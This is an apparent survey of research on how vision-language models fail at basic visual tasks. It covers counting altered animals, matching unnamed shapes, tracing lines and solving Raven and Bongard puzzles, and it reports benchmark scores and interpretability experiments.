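| Remove a part | Usual number | Wrong, but seldom the usual number |
| Show the same number of plain shapes | Right | Wrong |
| Keep the parts but remove the background | More often right | Still wrong |

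Images with parts removed give good evidence that a model is recalling the usual number, because that number is too high for these images, while skipping items would make the answer too low. In CounterCount, models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of these images, compared with 22% to 36% of images with parts added. The wording of the question may contribute, since "How many tails does this cat have?" presupposes at least one tail and makes zero an odd answer.

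*Vision Language Models are Biased* tested images with the background removed, which keeps the parts to be counted but hides much of what makes the subject recognizable. For animals, this meant cropping the image to the legs. Across all seven domains, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate, the share of answers that gave the usual number, fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Only about half of the answers that moved away from the usual number became right, and other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27% of the total. Recognizing the subject therefore caused many of the errors, but the models still often miscounted when the subject was harder to recognize.

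A more direct test produced different results in two models. The researchers showed each model one ordinary and one altered animal, both with correct labels, and then warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, so it could often count the legs once it stopped relying on the usual number. o4-mini gave the usual number for 13% of the animals, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. It mostly replaced one wrong number with another, which suggests it couldn't count the legs reliably.

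LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, makes counting errors that expectations about animals can't fully explain. It answered "four" for 99% of five-legged mammals, although a linear probe on its vision encoder could tell four legs from five 95% of the time. The probe's score may be inflated, because only the five-legged pictures had been edited and the probe could have detected traces of editing. On plain images of four or five rectangles, the probe was right 99% of the time and the model 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

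### Worked examples as a test

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models up to 32 pictures with correct answers before asking about a new one. Their paper, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, uses "prior" to mean an expectation learned in training. They reason that examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so if the examples correct an error, the model probably had the necessary ability already.

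With 16 examples, accuracy on altered animals rose by 33 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and 29 points for the 235-billion-parameter version. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. On images of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where a model has no reason to expect a particular number, the examples didn't consistently improve accuracy, and they lowered it for some numbers, including 10 and 15. Examples seem to help a model use an ability it already has, but a few examples don't teach it to count larger sets.

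The gain on animals may overstate how much the models counted. Because the examples mix ordinary and altered animals, a model could also learn from them that the usual number is often wrong, and improve somewhat just by avoiding it. That strategy would lower accuracy on ordinary animals, which did fall by 7 and 6 points. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the models replacing reliable recall with unreliable counting.

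Their second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no examples. They identified the visual tokens whose internal vectors corresponded to the animal's identity, such as "peacock", and blocked them while the model generated its answer. Combined accuracy on ordinary and altered animals rose from 40.9% to 58.8% for Gemma 4 31B and by 14 points for Qwen3-VL-32B. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens did less well. The result agrees with the background experiment, and the method changes much less of the image.

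### Instructions, reasoning and pointing

Telling a model to be careful has little effect. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, telling models to answer only from what is visible raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were altered, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The warning did not change people's accuracy, which was already near 100%.

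The two studies found different effects from naming the subject in the question. In the 2025 study, naming it cut accuracy by an average of 4.75 points across two models. About half of that drop came from the chess questions, and accuracy on animals did not change because it was already near zero. In CounterCount, replacing "parrot" with "animal" made almost no difference across 16 models. For animals at least, the image alone seems enough to make models give the usual number. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

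In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, the accuracy of o3, o4-mini and Grok 4 rose with the number of reasoning tokens to a peak of about 40% and then fell, while the bias rate kept falling. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to "overthinking". But the models set their own reasoning length, so the images with the longest reasoning probably include the hardest ones. The curve therefore doesn't show that stopping earlier would have helped. o3 used no reasoning tokens for 36% of the questions.

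The same caution applies to tool use. When o4-mini could crop and zoom, it did so for only 30% of the questions, and it was right on 52% of those, against 25% overall. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave models ready-made crops and enlargements of the altered region, so they didn't have to decide whether to zoom. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but did little for several open models or made them worse.

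Models that specialize in pointing did much better on animals. Moondream-2B, a small model whose counting function lists a coordinate for every item, was right on about 74% of the altered animals. Molmo-72B was right on about 90% when it pointed. The five general models averaged 2%, and telling them to locate each leg before counting added less than a percentage point. But pointing does not help with every kind of image. Moondream-2B scored 2% on the game boards and zero on the patterned grids. Pointing seems to work best when the items are separate objects that a coordinate can mark.

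### Attention to the parts that matter

Recognizing a subject could lead a model to neglect the parts it has to count. To check, Alzahrani and colleagues measured how strongly the last input token attended to the visual tokens covering those parts. Attention was 35% higher for right answers than for wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 20% higher in Gemma 3 4B. This is a correlation, and parts that stand out might both attract more attention and be easier to count.

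They then doubled or tripled the weight on the counted parts in the 5% to 10% of attention heads that already focused most on those parts, and in some settings also blocked the rest of the image. Accuracy on altered images rose by 3.3 points on average across 14 open models, and the bias rate fell by 4.0 points.

Even this gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model on the same images they used to measure the gain, and they used human annotations to locate the parts. For Gemma 4 31B, the gain was 0.9 points, or five images out of 554. Changing attention on synthetic images also helped little.

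Attending to the right place may not be enough for a model to count correctly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in its last layer, attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo but still answered "four".

*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap outside counting in small open models. The models had to fill a blank in a caption, such as the sport that some women were playing on a beach. The text suggests volleyball, but the picture shows the women playing soccer and the men playing volleyball. When a model stuck with the wrong word, it could still confirm that the right thing was in the picture 64% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, but it correctly rejected the misleading alternative only 16% to 30% of the time.

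The correct answer to those last questions was always "no", so the models' tendency to say "yes" explains some of the failures. That tendency doesn't explain why the same models rejected the alternative 53% to 61% of the time when they had used the image to correct the word. Fang and colleagues conclude that more attention to the image cannot by itself stop a model from relying on its expectations.

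### Has the bias shrunk?

The bias has probably weakened since early 2025, but it was still large in models from mid-2026. GPT-5 scored 30.72% on the 2025 test, with a bias rate of 57%, compared with an average of 76% for the original five models. Most of its improvement came from chess pieces, where it was right 85% of the time, compared with only 5% for altered animals. Grok 4 had a lower bias rate, 54%, but scored only 17.71% because it made more errors of other kinds.

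The newest scores come from CounterCount, which includes models released in the summer of 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 96.9% of ordinary images, the highest score of any model, but on only 47.5% of altered ones. Two open models did better on altered images, Gemma 4 31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. The scores on altered images aren't comparable with the 17.05% of 2025, because CounterCount offers four options, so guessing gives 25%, and many of its alterations are larger than one extra part.

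Newer models aren't consistently less biased. On the five tasks of Wang and colleagues, which mix ordinary and altered images, Qwen3.5 27B scored 44.1% without examples, while the older Qwen3-VL 32B scored 69.9%. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on ordinary images and 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. Their prompts drew attention to the usual fact before asking the question, which makes the test harsher than the others.

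The CounterCount scores are for models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models, with up to 16,384 tokens, raised accuracy on altered images by an average of only 3.8 points. Alzahrani and colleagues did not test this on Sonnet 5 or on the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may gain more from reasoning, as Gemini 3.7 Flash appears to on plain dots.

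## Can models compare shapes that have no name?

Expectations can't mislead a model about a squiggle, because a squiggle isn't a recognizable object. Many models still match squiggles badly, even when their internal vectors contain enough detail to tell the shapes apart.

### Stars and squiggles

In the matching task of Shahgir and colleagues, a model picks which of four shapes, labeled A to D, matches a reference. The researchers ran the task in three ways. In the first, the model names a letter immediately. In the second, it reasons in writing first. In the third, the researchers choose the match themselves by comparing the vectors of the visual tokens that cover each shape and picking the candidate most similar to the reference. They do this at every layer of the language model component and report the best layer.

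| Model | Familiar shapes: letter only | Familiar: with reasoning | Familiar: comparing vectors | Squiggles: letter only | Squiggles: with reasoning | Squiggles: comparing vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.7% | 91.8% | 98.5% | 40.2% | 42.9% | 89.3% |
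| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.1% | 90.9% | 89.5% | 32.6% | 31.4% | 90.4% |

Qwen3-VL-8B matches familiar shapes almost perfectly but is right on only 57.1% of squiggles, and reasoning lowers that to 37.7%. Comparing the model's vectors for the shapes gives the right answer 86.1% of the time. The researchers supply each shape's location for this comparison, and they choose the best layer on the same questions they use to report the score. Neither advantage is likely to explain a gap of 29 points, since the model also has to find the familiar shapes and has no trouble there.

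InternVL3.5-14B is a cleaner test case than the Qwen models because its vectors separate squiggles about as well as familiar shapes. Yet when it reasons in writing, it is right on 90.9% of familiar shapes but 31.4% of squiggles, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The written reasoning suggests that these errors come from vague descriptions. With no word like "star" to match, Qwen3-VL-2B described a reference squiggle as a tangled mass with a "roof-like" top, described one of the wrong candidates in the same words, and chose it. Such a description fits several squiggles equally well, so relying on it can lead the model to choose any of them.

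Shahgir and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs. They took pairs of images in which annotators had marked matching points on objects like bicycles, and sorted the points into those with a common name (a pedal) and those without one (the junction between the handlebars and the stem). Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning in writing, matched 65.3% of the named points and 47.9% of the unnamed ones. Matching the points by comparing the model's vectors gave 68.6% and 61.6%, so the unnamed points were somewhat harder to distinguish, but not by enough to account for the whole gap in the written answers.

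The face results are weaker evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 83.9% of celebrity faces and 65.7% of invented ones, but comparing its vectors produced almost the same gap, 92.8% against 74.1%. The model may therefore represent famous faces in more detail, perhaps because it saw many pictures of them in training. The painting results have the same problem. When asked which of four paintings matched the style of a fifth, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 72.0% of the time for painters it could identify and 47.8% for others, but its vectors also separated the identifiable painters better. Those painters probably have more distinctive styles to begin with.

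### Reading words off the visual tokens

To see whether models attach names to shapes internally, the researchers used the logit lens. A language model turns its last layer's vector into a word by scoring every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same scoring to vectors from earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of which word each vector is closest to.

For a visual token on a star, Gemma 3 12B produced unrelated words such as "and" and "from" up to about layer 30. Words like "triangle" and "pointed" appeared over the next few layers, then "star" at about layer 34, and finally "five", presumably for the number of points. A token on a squiggle produced "legs", which describes nothing in the image.

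Shahgir and colleagues measured how different the words for two shapes were. If *A* is the set of words that the logit lens produces for one shape and *B* the set for another, the distance between them is

D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one shape yields "star", "five", "red" and "polygon", and another yields "circle", "round", "red" and "polygon". They share two of the six distinct words, so the distance is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Two squiggles that both yield only "line" and "legs" have a distance of zero. From layer 4 onward, the average distance between familiar shapes was larger than the average distance between squiggles in both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

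This correlation fits the idea that the models compare names, but doesn't establish it. Familiar shapes are also easier to tell apart, so their words would probably differ more even in a model that never used the words to answer.

### Teaching a name, or teaching the comparison

Shahgir and colleagues then taught Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma 3 4B to name ten squiggles, using one of three sets of arbitrary names: ordinary objects such as "cup" and "anchor", people's names such as "John", or random strings such as "0QK2Z2". The models trained on single images with one or two shapes, so they never practiced matching a shape across two images.

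| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| People | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Objects | 86.0% | 50.5% |

All six trained models improved on the matching task. After learning the object names, Qwen3-VL-2B wrote that the reference and candidate D were both bricks, and answered D, which is direct evidence of a model matching shapes by name. The names probably don't explain all of the improvement. Training also made the models' vectors for the squiggles easier to tell apart, so the models may have learned to see the squiggles in finer detail as well as to name them.

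The second remedy was to train the models on the matching task itself, using 1,000 pairs of images of squiggles drawn through 30 random points. The test shapes were all new to the models. Some were simpler or more complicated squiggles, and others were mazes made of straight lines on a grid. The models had to answer with a letter without reasoning first.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
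| New squiggles, 30 points | 28.8% → 98.7% | 31.9% → 98.7% |
| New squiggles, 100 points | 28.7% → 61.4% | 27.0% → 63.2% |
| Mazes, 5 × 5 | 28.6% → 90.5% | 31.9% → 99.3% |
| Mazes, 10 × 10 | 24.0% → 62.8% | 28.0% → 81.1% |
| Invented faces | 41.1% → 60.4% | 32.4% → 38.8% |
| Named points in photographs | 36.6% → 52.3% | 26.1% → 35.5% |
| Unnamed points in photographs | 32.4% → 38.1% | 25.7% → 27.8% |

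Practice at comparing shapes generalizes better than learning their names because each name belongs to one shape. Learning to call one squiggle "anchor" doesn't give a model a label for the next squiggle or a maze, but a model that has learned to compare two regions of an image can do it with any shape. Logit lens results support this reading. Qwen3-VL-2B was more accurate after matching practice than after learning object names, even though the words the lens showed for different squiggles overlapped more.

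On photographs, however, practice with nameless squiggles helped Qwen3-VL-2B almost three times as much on named points as on unnamed ones. The model may therefore have learned, in part, how to do this kind of question, such as how to find the label "REF" and the four candidates, which would have let it use its old shortcut more effectively.

Even so, the squiggle results show that the design of these models does not prevent them from comparing unnamed shapes, since 1,000 examples fixed the problem. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that models learn to rely on names because ordinary training rewards it. Captions and questions about images are mostly about things with names, so a model rarely has to compare two shapes directly.

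### Tests that people find easy

Squiggle matching is one narrow task. Several broader tests compare models with people on questions that need little knowledge.

For *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) drew on children's textbooks and standardized tests of visual development. They chose about 100 example images, collected some 4,000 similar ones from the internet, and kept a question only if two experts independently agreed on its answer. The final 388 questions cover 22 types in four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines, understanding 3D structure and completing patterns. About two-thirds require a written answer instead of a choice from a list.

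Sixteen adults with university degrees answered 94.1% of the questions correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7% at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model that consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. These comparisons are rough because the children all came from one school and each question is worth five points.

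Some of the largest gaps between people and models in *Baby Vision* were on unnamed shapes. People found the identical figures in a set 80% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the best model. On a task that involves tracing tangled lines to their ends, people scored 89.5%, GPT-5.2 31.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 13.2%. In one such puzzle, which connects pieces of trash to colored bins, Gemini's reasoning shows it switching from one line to another where they cross.

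Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck", meaning that models translate an image into words before reasoning about it and lose whatever the words can't express. Shahgir and colleagues give a similar explanation. Chen and colleagues support theirs mostly by interpreting the models' mistakes, and their additional experiment adds little. They asked image-generating models to draw the answers on the picture, which avoids words in the output. The best model solved 18.3% of the questions, and none solved any maze or line-following puzzles. The models and scoring method were different from those in the main test, so the comparison is loose, but removing the need to answer in words didn't make the tracing puzzles easy.

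Scores on the test have since risen. In June 2026 the benchmark tracker LLM Stats listed Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 68.5%. If the test conditions were similar, models closed over 40% of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and adults in a few months.

In *The Percept-V Challenge*, Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues (2025) used 6,000 images generated by a program rather than taken from the internet. The images cover 30 tasks, such as counting circles, matching shapes to their shadows and sorting lines by length. Each task has 20 levels of difficulty, usually set by the number of objects. Sixteen students answered a random sample of the questions and got 95.4% right. On the same questions, the best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 68.7%, while GPT-5 mini scored 56.8% and GPT-4o scored 31.9%.

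Most of the shapes in this test have ordinary names. Gemma 4 31B identified every shape correctly in one task, and counted up to 20 black circles without an error in 200 images. But it was right on only 46.0% of the questions about shadows, and on only 16.5% of the images in which it had to list nested circles, diamonds, hexagons and octagons in order. Those nested shapes all have names, so a lack of names can't be the only problem.

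The scoring method makes some of these figures understate how well the models perceive the images. In the hardest task, the model has to say whether each of 20 colors appears in the image, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Gemma 4 31B scored 5.5%, which would mean it was right about 86% of the time on each color if its errors were independent. But people scored 90% under the same rule.

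Adding one worked example lowered GPT-4o's average from 29.3% to 17.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 52.3% to 44.4%, because the models mixed up details of the example with those of the question. Examples did help the models that Wang and colleagues tested on altered animals, but those models could often count the legs without examples.

Zhou and colleagues report the worst scores relative to chance. Their images can be classified only by seeing how the whole figure connects. On the easiest level, where a model can score 33.3% without using the image, seven models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 12% and 33.3%. Each model also chose the same mix of answer letters whichever class of image it saw, so its answers were unrelated to the image.

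In each company's family of models, the stronger reasoner scored lower. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning may interfere with perception, but their own analysis weakens that explanation. If a model's answers don't depend on the image, its accuracy reflects only which letters it prefers. OpenAI's o3 scored 12% because it favored option A, which is never correct. The paper also gives no human scores, so it is unclear how hard people find these images. Another concern is that the easiest images are 29 pixels on a side, so unless they are enlarged first, each would fit almost entirely inside a single 28 × 28 visual token of Qwen2.5-VL.

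### Circles that touch

An older test showed that models could struggle even with familiar shapes when the shapes were close together. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks. The models had to count the times two lines cross, say whether two circles overlap, name the letter inside a red oval, count overlapping circles, count nested squares, count the rows and columns of a grid, and count colored paths on a simplified subway map.

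GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude averaged 58.07%, where guessing would give 24%. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%. The researchers assumed without testing that people would score 100%. Accuracy fell as shapes moved closer together, and some models approached 100% with more space between them. Two reasoning models of the time did no better than the ordinary ones.

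Linear probes on the vision encoders of two small open models correctly predicted whether two circles touched, and how many times two lines crossed, at least 99.47% of the time, so the encoders' output still contained the relevant detail.

Later scores are available mainly for small models. In April 2026, Wizwand's tracker page *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind* listed Qwen3-VL-8B at 61.9, InternVL3.5-8B at 45.4 and GPT-5 Nano at 40.2. Qwen3-VL-8B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, scored slightly above the average of the leading models of 2024, and the other two scored below it.

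### Tasks that need repeated looking

The hardest of these tests for current models is ActiveVision, which Zhang, Tao and colleagues published in July 2026 in *An Exam for Active Observers*. It has 85 questions, five for each of 17 tasks. In one task, the model counts the closed loops in a tangle of ropes. In another, it follows a single rope and lists the labeled points along it. In a third, it counts the scraps of fabric that match a template. A program draws each puzzle with exact geometry, and an image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic picture.

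Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per question. Their accuracy also shows that the generated pictures preserve the right answers. The models answered without tools, at their highest reasoning settings.

| Model | Right answers out of 85 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 4.7% |
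| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2.4% |
| People (average of three) | 81.7 | 96.1% |

GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. With five questions per task, a zero is weak evidence about that task, because a model that could solve 45% of such questions would still miss all five about one time in 20. The overall result is much more reliable. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any of these, scored 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

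Zhang and colleagues argue that these tasks require active observation, in which each look at an image depends on what the previous look found. A person following a rope moves their eyes along it, checks a crossing and goes back if they have lost their place. A vision-language model's encoder processes the image only once, before any reasoning starts. If the model then reasoned from a verbal summary of the picture, it would lose the details the answer depends on. The researchers made the pictures hard to summarize by placing objects at arbitrary positions and giving every outline and curve a new random shape. Twenty scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations, too many for a short description.

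A model that encodes an image only once can still revisit it in a sense, because the visual tokens remain in its input and it can attend to different ones at every step of its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the question as one about models' behavior rather than their architecture.

The errors fit this explanation. On counting tasks, the models missed a larger share of the objects when there were more to count. On the three tasks that require listing points along a path, most answers went wrong in the first one or two steps, and no model listed a whole path correctly in any of 18 runs. When comparing two panels, the models missed between 73% and 100% of the differences and rarely reported one that wasn't there. In several runs, the model answered "none" almost every time.

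More reasoning helped little. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to the maximum increased accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, but each question cost nearly 100 times as much. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 did no better with the image than without it. Spending 31 times as much per question on Claude Fable 5 did not raise its accuracy.

Tools helped more when the researchers gave three coding agents the images and let them write and run programs, for example to crop a region or trace a line. The agent based on Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the questions, the one based on GPT-5.5 37.6%, and the one based on Claude Opus 4.8 24.7%. Each took 12 to 15 minutes per question on average. They did best at comparing shapes with a template, which a program can do by measuring. On the path-following tasks, the agents solved 10, 1 and 3 of the 25 questions, and none counted the loops in a tangle correctly.

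### Missing names, coarse patches or a single look

These studies support three explanations for the failures, and each predicts something different.

If missing names are the cause, models should do worse on unnamed shapes even when their vectors separate those shapes as well as named ones, and giving the shapes names should help. InternVL3.5-14B fits the first prediction, and the naming experiment fits the second. The explanation fits shape matching well, but it fits BlindTest and the nested shapes in *The Percept-V Challenge* poorly, because every shape there has a name. One could widen it to say that models lack words for exact positions and distances, such as how far apart two circles are, but then it would apply to almost any visual detail and predict much less.

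The evidence mostly goes against the explanation that patches are too coarse to pass the necessary detail to the language model component. If they were, larger images should help, because each patch would cover less of the scene. When Ghosh and colleagues doubled the width and height of their images, GPT-5 mini's average rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%. Halving them lowered it to 41.2%, so the original size already carried most of the detail the model could use. In BlindTest, accuracy at counting line crossings was similar for images 384 and 1,152 pixels wide. A company's software may shrink large images before the model receives them, which would hide any benefit from a larger size, but the probes and vector comparisons aren't affected by this, and they also show that the detail is present.

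Training experiments support the same conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 60,000 new images of the same kinds. Training only the language model component raised accuracy from 18.1% to 82.6%, so the unchanged encoder's output must already have held most of what the tasks needed. Training only the encoder raised accuracy to 75.8%, so either part can apparently adapt to the other. The gains hardly carried over to two other tests of basic perception, one of which uses photographs.

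Patches probably do matter for the most intricate shapes. After practice on squiggles with 30 points, both models in the study by Shahgir and colleagues fell to just over 60% on squiggles with 100 points. Fine curves that share one token may be impossible to separate, but the drop may also have occurred because the models had never practiced on such complicated shapes.

If models take only a single passive look at an image, they should be able to do tasks solvable in one step but not tasks that require a sequence of looks. Squiggle matching is solvable in one step. The trained models answered immediately with a letter, with no reasoning in which to look again, and were right 98.7% of the time. So comparing a few shapes doesn't require repeated looking, and a lack of repeated looking can't explain why untrained models fail at it.

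Following a line through crossings is different, because where to look next depends on where the line has led so far. Training has also helped less with this task. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,400 puzzles similar to theirs with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, and its score on completing a 2D pattern rose from 23.3% to 45.0%, but its score on following lines went from 10.8% to 9.6%. The training puzzles covered many tasks, so the model had little practice at each. None of these studies trained a model on line-following alone, as Shahgir and colleagues did with squiggles.

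The coding agents come closest to testing repeated looking, because they could view the image, crop it and view it again. They made between 18 and 26 image calls per question on average, and their scores rose a great deal. But they could also measure things with code, so the increase can't be attributed to looking alone. Their mistakes suggest that looking again isn't enough. In one maze, an agent's program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a path through it. The agent inspected the drawing, wrote that the path never crossed a hedge, and submitted the wrong answer.

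## Can models infer a rule from abstract figures?

Matching two squiggles only requires deciding whether they are the same, but finding a rule also requires working out which property of the figures matters. Six drawings might share a size, a number of parts or a feature that has no name, and nothing in the image marks the relevant one. A model can therefore fail because it misreads the figures, or because it reads them correctly but infers the wrong rule.

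### Two classic puzzles

Mikhail Bongard published the puzzles now called Bongard problems in his 1970 book *Pattern Recognition*. Each has six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state a rule that fits every drawing on one side and none on the other. Some rules are familiar, such as triangles against quadrilaterals. Others depend on a feature the solver has probably never had a reason to notice, as in problem 19, where the shapes on one side have a horizontal "neck" and those on the other have a vertical one.

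Bongard problems are hard for people too. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the average person solved about 47 of 99 problems and the top five solvers averaged about 63.

Raven's matrices, which the psychologist John Raven introduced in the 1930s, test fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. The solver sees a 3 × 3 grid of figures with the bottom-right cell missing and usually chooses the missing figure from eight options, so random guessing is correct 12.5% of the time. The figures follow rules along the rows or columns. Here is a simple matrix with a rule about number.

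| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 circle | 2 circles | 3 circles |
| Row 2 | 1 square | 2 squares | 3 squares |
| Row 3 | 1 triangle | 2 triangles | ? |

The shape stays the same along each row and the number goes up by one, so the answer is three triangles. (Adding the first two cells of each row also works, and gives the same answer.)

Suppose a model misses one of the three items in the last cell of both complete rows. It reads each row as 1, 2, 2, and the simplest rule that fits is that the third cell repeats the second. It answers "two triangles". Puzzle designers often make wrong options by changing one property of the right answer, so two triangles will probably be among the choices. The model reasoned correctly from its miscount, but anyone who sees only its answer might conclude that it can't follow a progression.

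Current models rarely miscount sets this small. But one common layout of computer-generated matrices has up to nine objects in a cell, and several of the models that Jia and colleagues tested could not reliably count that many.

### The same puzzle in words

One way to test reasoning separately from seeing is to describe the puzzle in text. *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) did this with Raven-style grids made from photographs. One cell might show three blue globes and another two red mugs. The model picks the missing cell from four options, so guessing gives 25%. In the simpler puzzles, the rule concerns one property (color, count or orientation) while the others vary freely. The prompt told the model which property to look at and, where relevant, what type of rule to expect, so the model had little left to infer.

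The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on nine types of these puzzles.

| Rule for each row | Color | Count | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cells the same | 96% | 61% | 22% |
| All three cells different | 88% | 52% | 35% |
| Two cells the same, one different | 51% | 24% | 31% |

GPT-5's accuracy on this test depends on both how easily it can see the property and how complicated the rule is. In the top row, the rule stays the same, but accuracy falls from 96% to about chance. GPT-5 can apply that rule, so its problem must be seeing which way the objects face. In the color column, the property is easy to see, but accuracy falls to 51% as the rule becomes more complicated.

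Small counting errors also add up over a grid. When the researchers asked GPT-5 how many objects a single cell contained, it picked the right number from four options 94.2% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would count all eight visible cells correctly only about 62% of the time (0.942⁸), and it could still make errors on the answer options. GPT-5 scored 50% on puzzles in which the number rises or falls along the row, and 52% on puzzles in which the third number is the sum or difference of the first two. Gemini 2.5 scored 77% and 76% on the same two types. The objects in these photographs are probably easier to count than those in most, because the researchers kept only photographs for which the pointing model Molmo's count matched the number in the search phrase used to find them.

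Malagurski Törtei and colleagues then replaced every picture with a phrase such as "3 blue globes". GPT-5's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.0% on the single-property puzzles and from 34.4% to 66.0% on harder puzzles that combine several properties. They conclude that the models can do the logic but have trouble turning images into symbols.

That conclusion is only partly justified. The phrase "3 blue globes" leaves out the background, the lighting and everything else in the photograph, so a model given the text has already been told which properties might matter. GPT-5 also got a third of the harder puzzles wrong in text, where there was no image to misread. GPT-4.1 scored only 43.6% on the single-property puzzles in text, lower than GPT-5 scored on the images. The human participants did only the benchmark's image-completion tasks, so we don't know how hard people find the rule puzzles.

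Enlarging the images from 512 to 2,048 pixels on a side raised GPT-5's accuracy on the single-property puzzles from 42.8% to 49.0%, but did not close the gap.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) found an even larger difference between formats. Ten models answered 140 Raven's matrices shown as images, with eight options each. They also answered 200 text matrices of character strings, with rules about properties like the number of vowels or alphabetical order.

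| Solver | Text matrices | Image matrices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 43% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 22% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 10% |

The best model on images, Qwen3-VL-235B, averaged 49%, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 40%. People did much better on the images and the models did better on text, so the images can't be unusually hard. But the two columns contain different puzzles with different rules, and different people solved them, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses when the same puzzle is an image instead of text. *VisRes Bench* gives better evidence on this because it keeps the rules fixed.

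Haznitrama and colleagues also gave the models hints about which patterns to look for. The hints had no significant effect, which the researchers suggest means the gap lies in abstract reasoning itself. But hints would not help a model that misreads the figures either, and the models' written reasoning shows that some did misread them. In one case, GPT-5 described a panel as having all nine positions filled and inferred an elaborate rule about overlaying the panels, when a simple local pattern gave the answer.

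The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) comes close to allowing a clean comparison between pictures and text. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the transformation and apply it to a new grid. Each color can be written as a digit, so the text version contains the same information as the picture.

People prefer to see a grid as a picture, where a symmetry or rotation stands out at once, but models have trouble reading it that way. When a 20 × 20 grid is an image, they often can't tell which color is at a given position and confuse that cell with its neighbors, according to *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025). The paper therefore proposes giving models the grid as both an image and text. Most earlier work on ARC used text alone.

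The puzzles remain hard even with precise input. Haznitrama and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the best published scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark, were 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 9.9% for GPT-5. If those scores come from text grids, as is usual, the models mostly failed to find the transformation.

### Supplying the rule

In February 2026, Langenfeld and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Bongard problems in two ways. In the classification task, the model saw the correct rule and five labeled drawings from each side, then had to sort the two remaining drawings. The researchers repeated this six times per problem so that every drawing was sorted once. In the other task, the model saw all twelve drawings and had to state the rule. An answer counted as correct only if two human judges both accepted it.

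| Solver | Drawings sorted correctly, rule given | Rules found, out of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.5% | 44 |
| GPT-4o with programs | 79.0% | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with programs | 86.5% | 51 |
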